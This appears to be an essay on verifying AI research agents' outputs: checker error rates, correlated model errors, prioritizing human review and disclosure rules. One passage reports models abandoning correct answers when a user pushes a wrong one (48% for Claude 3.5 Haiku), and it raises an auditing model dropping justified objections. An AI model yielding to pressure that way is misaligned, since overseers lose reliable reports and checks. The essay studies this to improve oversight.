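A checker's false discovery rate is the share of the claims it accepts that are false. Suppose 40 of 100 claims are true. A checker that accepts no claims has an undefined rate (0/0) and misses all 40 true claims. One that accepts 20 true claims and five false ones has a rate of 20% and misses 20 true claims. The second checker is more useful for most purposes, so the rate means little without the number of true claims missed.

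GPT-5.4, by contrast, labelled nearly all claims as valid and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. A checker that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the test, so this figure may reflect the mix of claims more than the model's judgment. Repeated self-refinement raised the false discovery rate for every model.

The study concludes that better pipeline design alone can't remove these biases. Its results support the narrower conclusion that the same pipeline can make one model too cautious and another too lenient. Anyone who changes the model should therefore retest the pipeline with both true and false claims.

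Critics may be more useful if they have to run a test. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes that a result made with an agent's help is incomplete until it includes the best attempt to falsify it. The agent could, for example, look for a confounder or repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices. In the community of 936 agents, scripts similarly tested referees' criticisms, and about half of the major criticisms overturned a conclusion.

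### Models that fail together

Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared seven models on 555 multiple-choice questions.

| Way of choosing the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 95.3% |
| Most common answer among the seven | 88.6% |
| Votes weighted by each model's past accuracy | 96.2% |
| Any of the seven is right | 99.8% |

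The average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, was 0.285. A simple formula converts this into an effective number of independent models:

*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) = 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.285) = 2.58

As more models with the same correlation are added, the equivalent number of independent models approaches 1/ρ, or about 3.5, so even a hundred models would count as fewer than four independent ones.

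A second checker also helps less when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. If two checkers each miss 20% of faulty results and their misses are independent, 4% of faulty results get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.285, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.285 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 8.6%.

Correlated errors were only part of the reason voting did badly here. The weakest model was right only 63% of the time, but its vote counted as much as the best model's, and ties counted as wrong. The models were also fairly old, and the questions were much simpler than judging a research paper.

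Letting models respond to one another can introduce new errors. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku abandoned 48% of its correct answers and GPT-4o abandoned 8%. Haiku also accepted almost every valid correction, so it would have scored very well on a test with only valid corrections. An auditing model that behaved the same way could drop a justified objection when the research agent disagreed. Nee and colleagues recommend that models first answer separately and then identify the evidence for any changed answer.

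### Where to put human review

Agents can produce claims faster than people can check them, so reviewers have to choose which to check. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes agents searching for a material that can survive an extreme environment. They propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but there is instrument time for only two. People could not carefully review all 10,000 proposals, but they can examine how the last few were chosen.

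Reviewers can roughly prioritize claims by multiplying the probability that a claim is wrong, the probability that a reviewer would notice, and the cost of acting on it. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors. Checking a claim with a 30% chance of being wrong before a $1,000 experiment saves $150 on average, while checking one with a 5% chance of being wrong before a $100,000 experiment saves $2,500. The second check is the better use of the reviewer's time, even though that claim is less likely to be wrong.

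The position of a check in the workflow also matters. In the release experiment, 20 of the 37 invalid outputs came from faults in shared steps. A person who checked the shared input once could have protected both outputs that depended on it.

DeBardeleben argues that agents may run low-risk experiments by themselves, but that a separate review should decide which results the programme accepts as evidence. An agent that asks for review should explain why and say what remains unresolved. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) similarly argues for an auditable signal to stop and call in a person, including when none of the hypotheses under consideration is adequate.

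An agent won't ask for help with a mistake it hasn't detected, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the claims it didn't flag. If 10% of those claims are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.9³⁰), though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

Frequent requests for approval can make review worse. DeBardeleben cites an argument by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that a fast stream of agent actions can overload people and turn review into routine approval. Automation bias would add to the problem. One remedy is to pause the agent at a few important points and give the reviewer time to examine its work. DiscoveryAgent does this between rounds of research, when a scientist can question an audit agent and then choose the next hypothesis. On the protein task, its predictions correlated somewhat better with measured effects when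 a scientist guided it (0.55) than when it ran autonomously (0.53). The comparison didn't measure how many errors the scientist stopped.

Some claims can't currently be checked. Ding and colleagues point out that a new hypothesis may have no published finding to match, no existing data to test it on, and no experiment that anyone can run right away. A reviewer can decide whether such a hypothesis deserves an experiment but can't confirm that it is true.

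### What disclosure would have to include

Journals and funders can make checking easier by asking authors to record which results depend on AI-written code and how they checked that code. A general statement that the authors used AI is of limited help. Nee and colleagues' preprint has a fairly detailed statement that AI assisted with the literature search, code, diagnostics, figures and language, and that the human authors checked the work and take full responsibility. Readers can see from this who is accountable, but the statement doesn't include either of those records. The preprint's data and code are available only on request.

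A reviewer needs to know which run produced a number to catch a misattribution, and also needs a list of the runs the paper left out to notice selective reporting. In Shah's experiment, the language model that reviewed papers did little better than chance until it received the logs and code. If a disclosure rule required those files and a record linking each main result to its run, reviewers could check the paper against the runs.
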